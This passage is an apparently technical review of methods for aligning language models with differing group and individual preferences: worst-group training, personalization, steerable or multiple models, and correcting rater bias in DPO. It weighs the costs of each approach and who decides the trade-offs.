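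The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group. A person who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of their policies, and each comparison updates the policies of all those groups. This lets the algorithm handle overlapping groups without learning a policy for every combination. But a group's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of its members in the data, so a group one-quarter the size has roughly twice the error. The theoretical guarantee covers only the groups the developer named before training.

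*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and proposes adapting models to individuals. In its example, 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, though a user could get either from the same model by asking. Adapting a model doesn't necessarily reduce its general ability. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trains models by comparing each reward with the past rewards of users with similar preferences, and the resulting models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

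The benefits for real users are less certain. Individual profiles helped PRISM's returning raters only marginally, and adding demographic profiles to prompts often made a model's predictions worse.

Offering several models is simpler for users, who can try them and choose, but it costs the developer more. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) note in *BA-DPO* that methods that give each type of rater a separate reward have to train a separate model for each type. The developer must also test every model for safety and keep it up to date. A small group may still have no model built for it.

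### What each response costs

| Response | When it fits | Cost to the majority | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More training data from the group | The model knows too little about the group's preferences | Little if preferences are compatible; its preferred responses lose weight if they conflict | The developer, through each group's share of the data |
| Worst-group training | Everyone must get the same response | Possibly large, depending on χ | Whoever defines the groups and sets χ |
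| A steerable model | Groups want different responses to the same prompt | Little, apart from the effort of stating a preference | The user, unless the developer infers the preference |
| Several models | Tastes differ on many kinds of prompt | Higher development costs, which may raise prices | The user, among the models the developer offers |

The case for worst-group training is strongest when a group's loss is serious and nothing else can prevent it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows that a model can score higher on an average objective while making the worst-served group even worse off, but it can't do so on a worst-group objective.

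But such an objective doesn't account for how much everyone else loses, so it would rank win rates of 52% and 51% in two groups above 80% and 50%.

There is also a principled argument for averages. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under those assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. This doesn't justify maximising a win rate, because the option with the higher win rate can have the lower sum of utilities, as in the college-admissions example. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions still has reason to look for small groups with a lot at stake.

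Developers must also decide which preferences a model should follow. Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters who favoured responses signed with names associated with a particular gender or race. After DPO training on these raters' preferences, a model that had begun with balanced signatures used the favoured kind 96% of the time. Their method, which gives each rater a separate bias term, removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But they prove that comparisons alone can't show whether a feature makes responses better or the raters merely share a bias towards it, because both explanations predict the same choices. They call the decision about what to correct a normative one.

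Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. For now, the developer usually makes that decision by choosing the groups, their weights and the value of χ. The developer could instead ask a representative panel, or members of the affected group, which trade-off they would accept. Either way, the report should state who chose the trade-off and what the majority gave up.

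Whichever response the developer picks, it should repeat the evaluation with new raters, and again whenever the underlying model changes. On one model, Marchenko and Somov found four sets of instructions that significantly helped the group that started out worst. When they used the same instructions with two other models, none of the gains held, and two of the four sets made that group's results significantly worse on at least one of those models.
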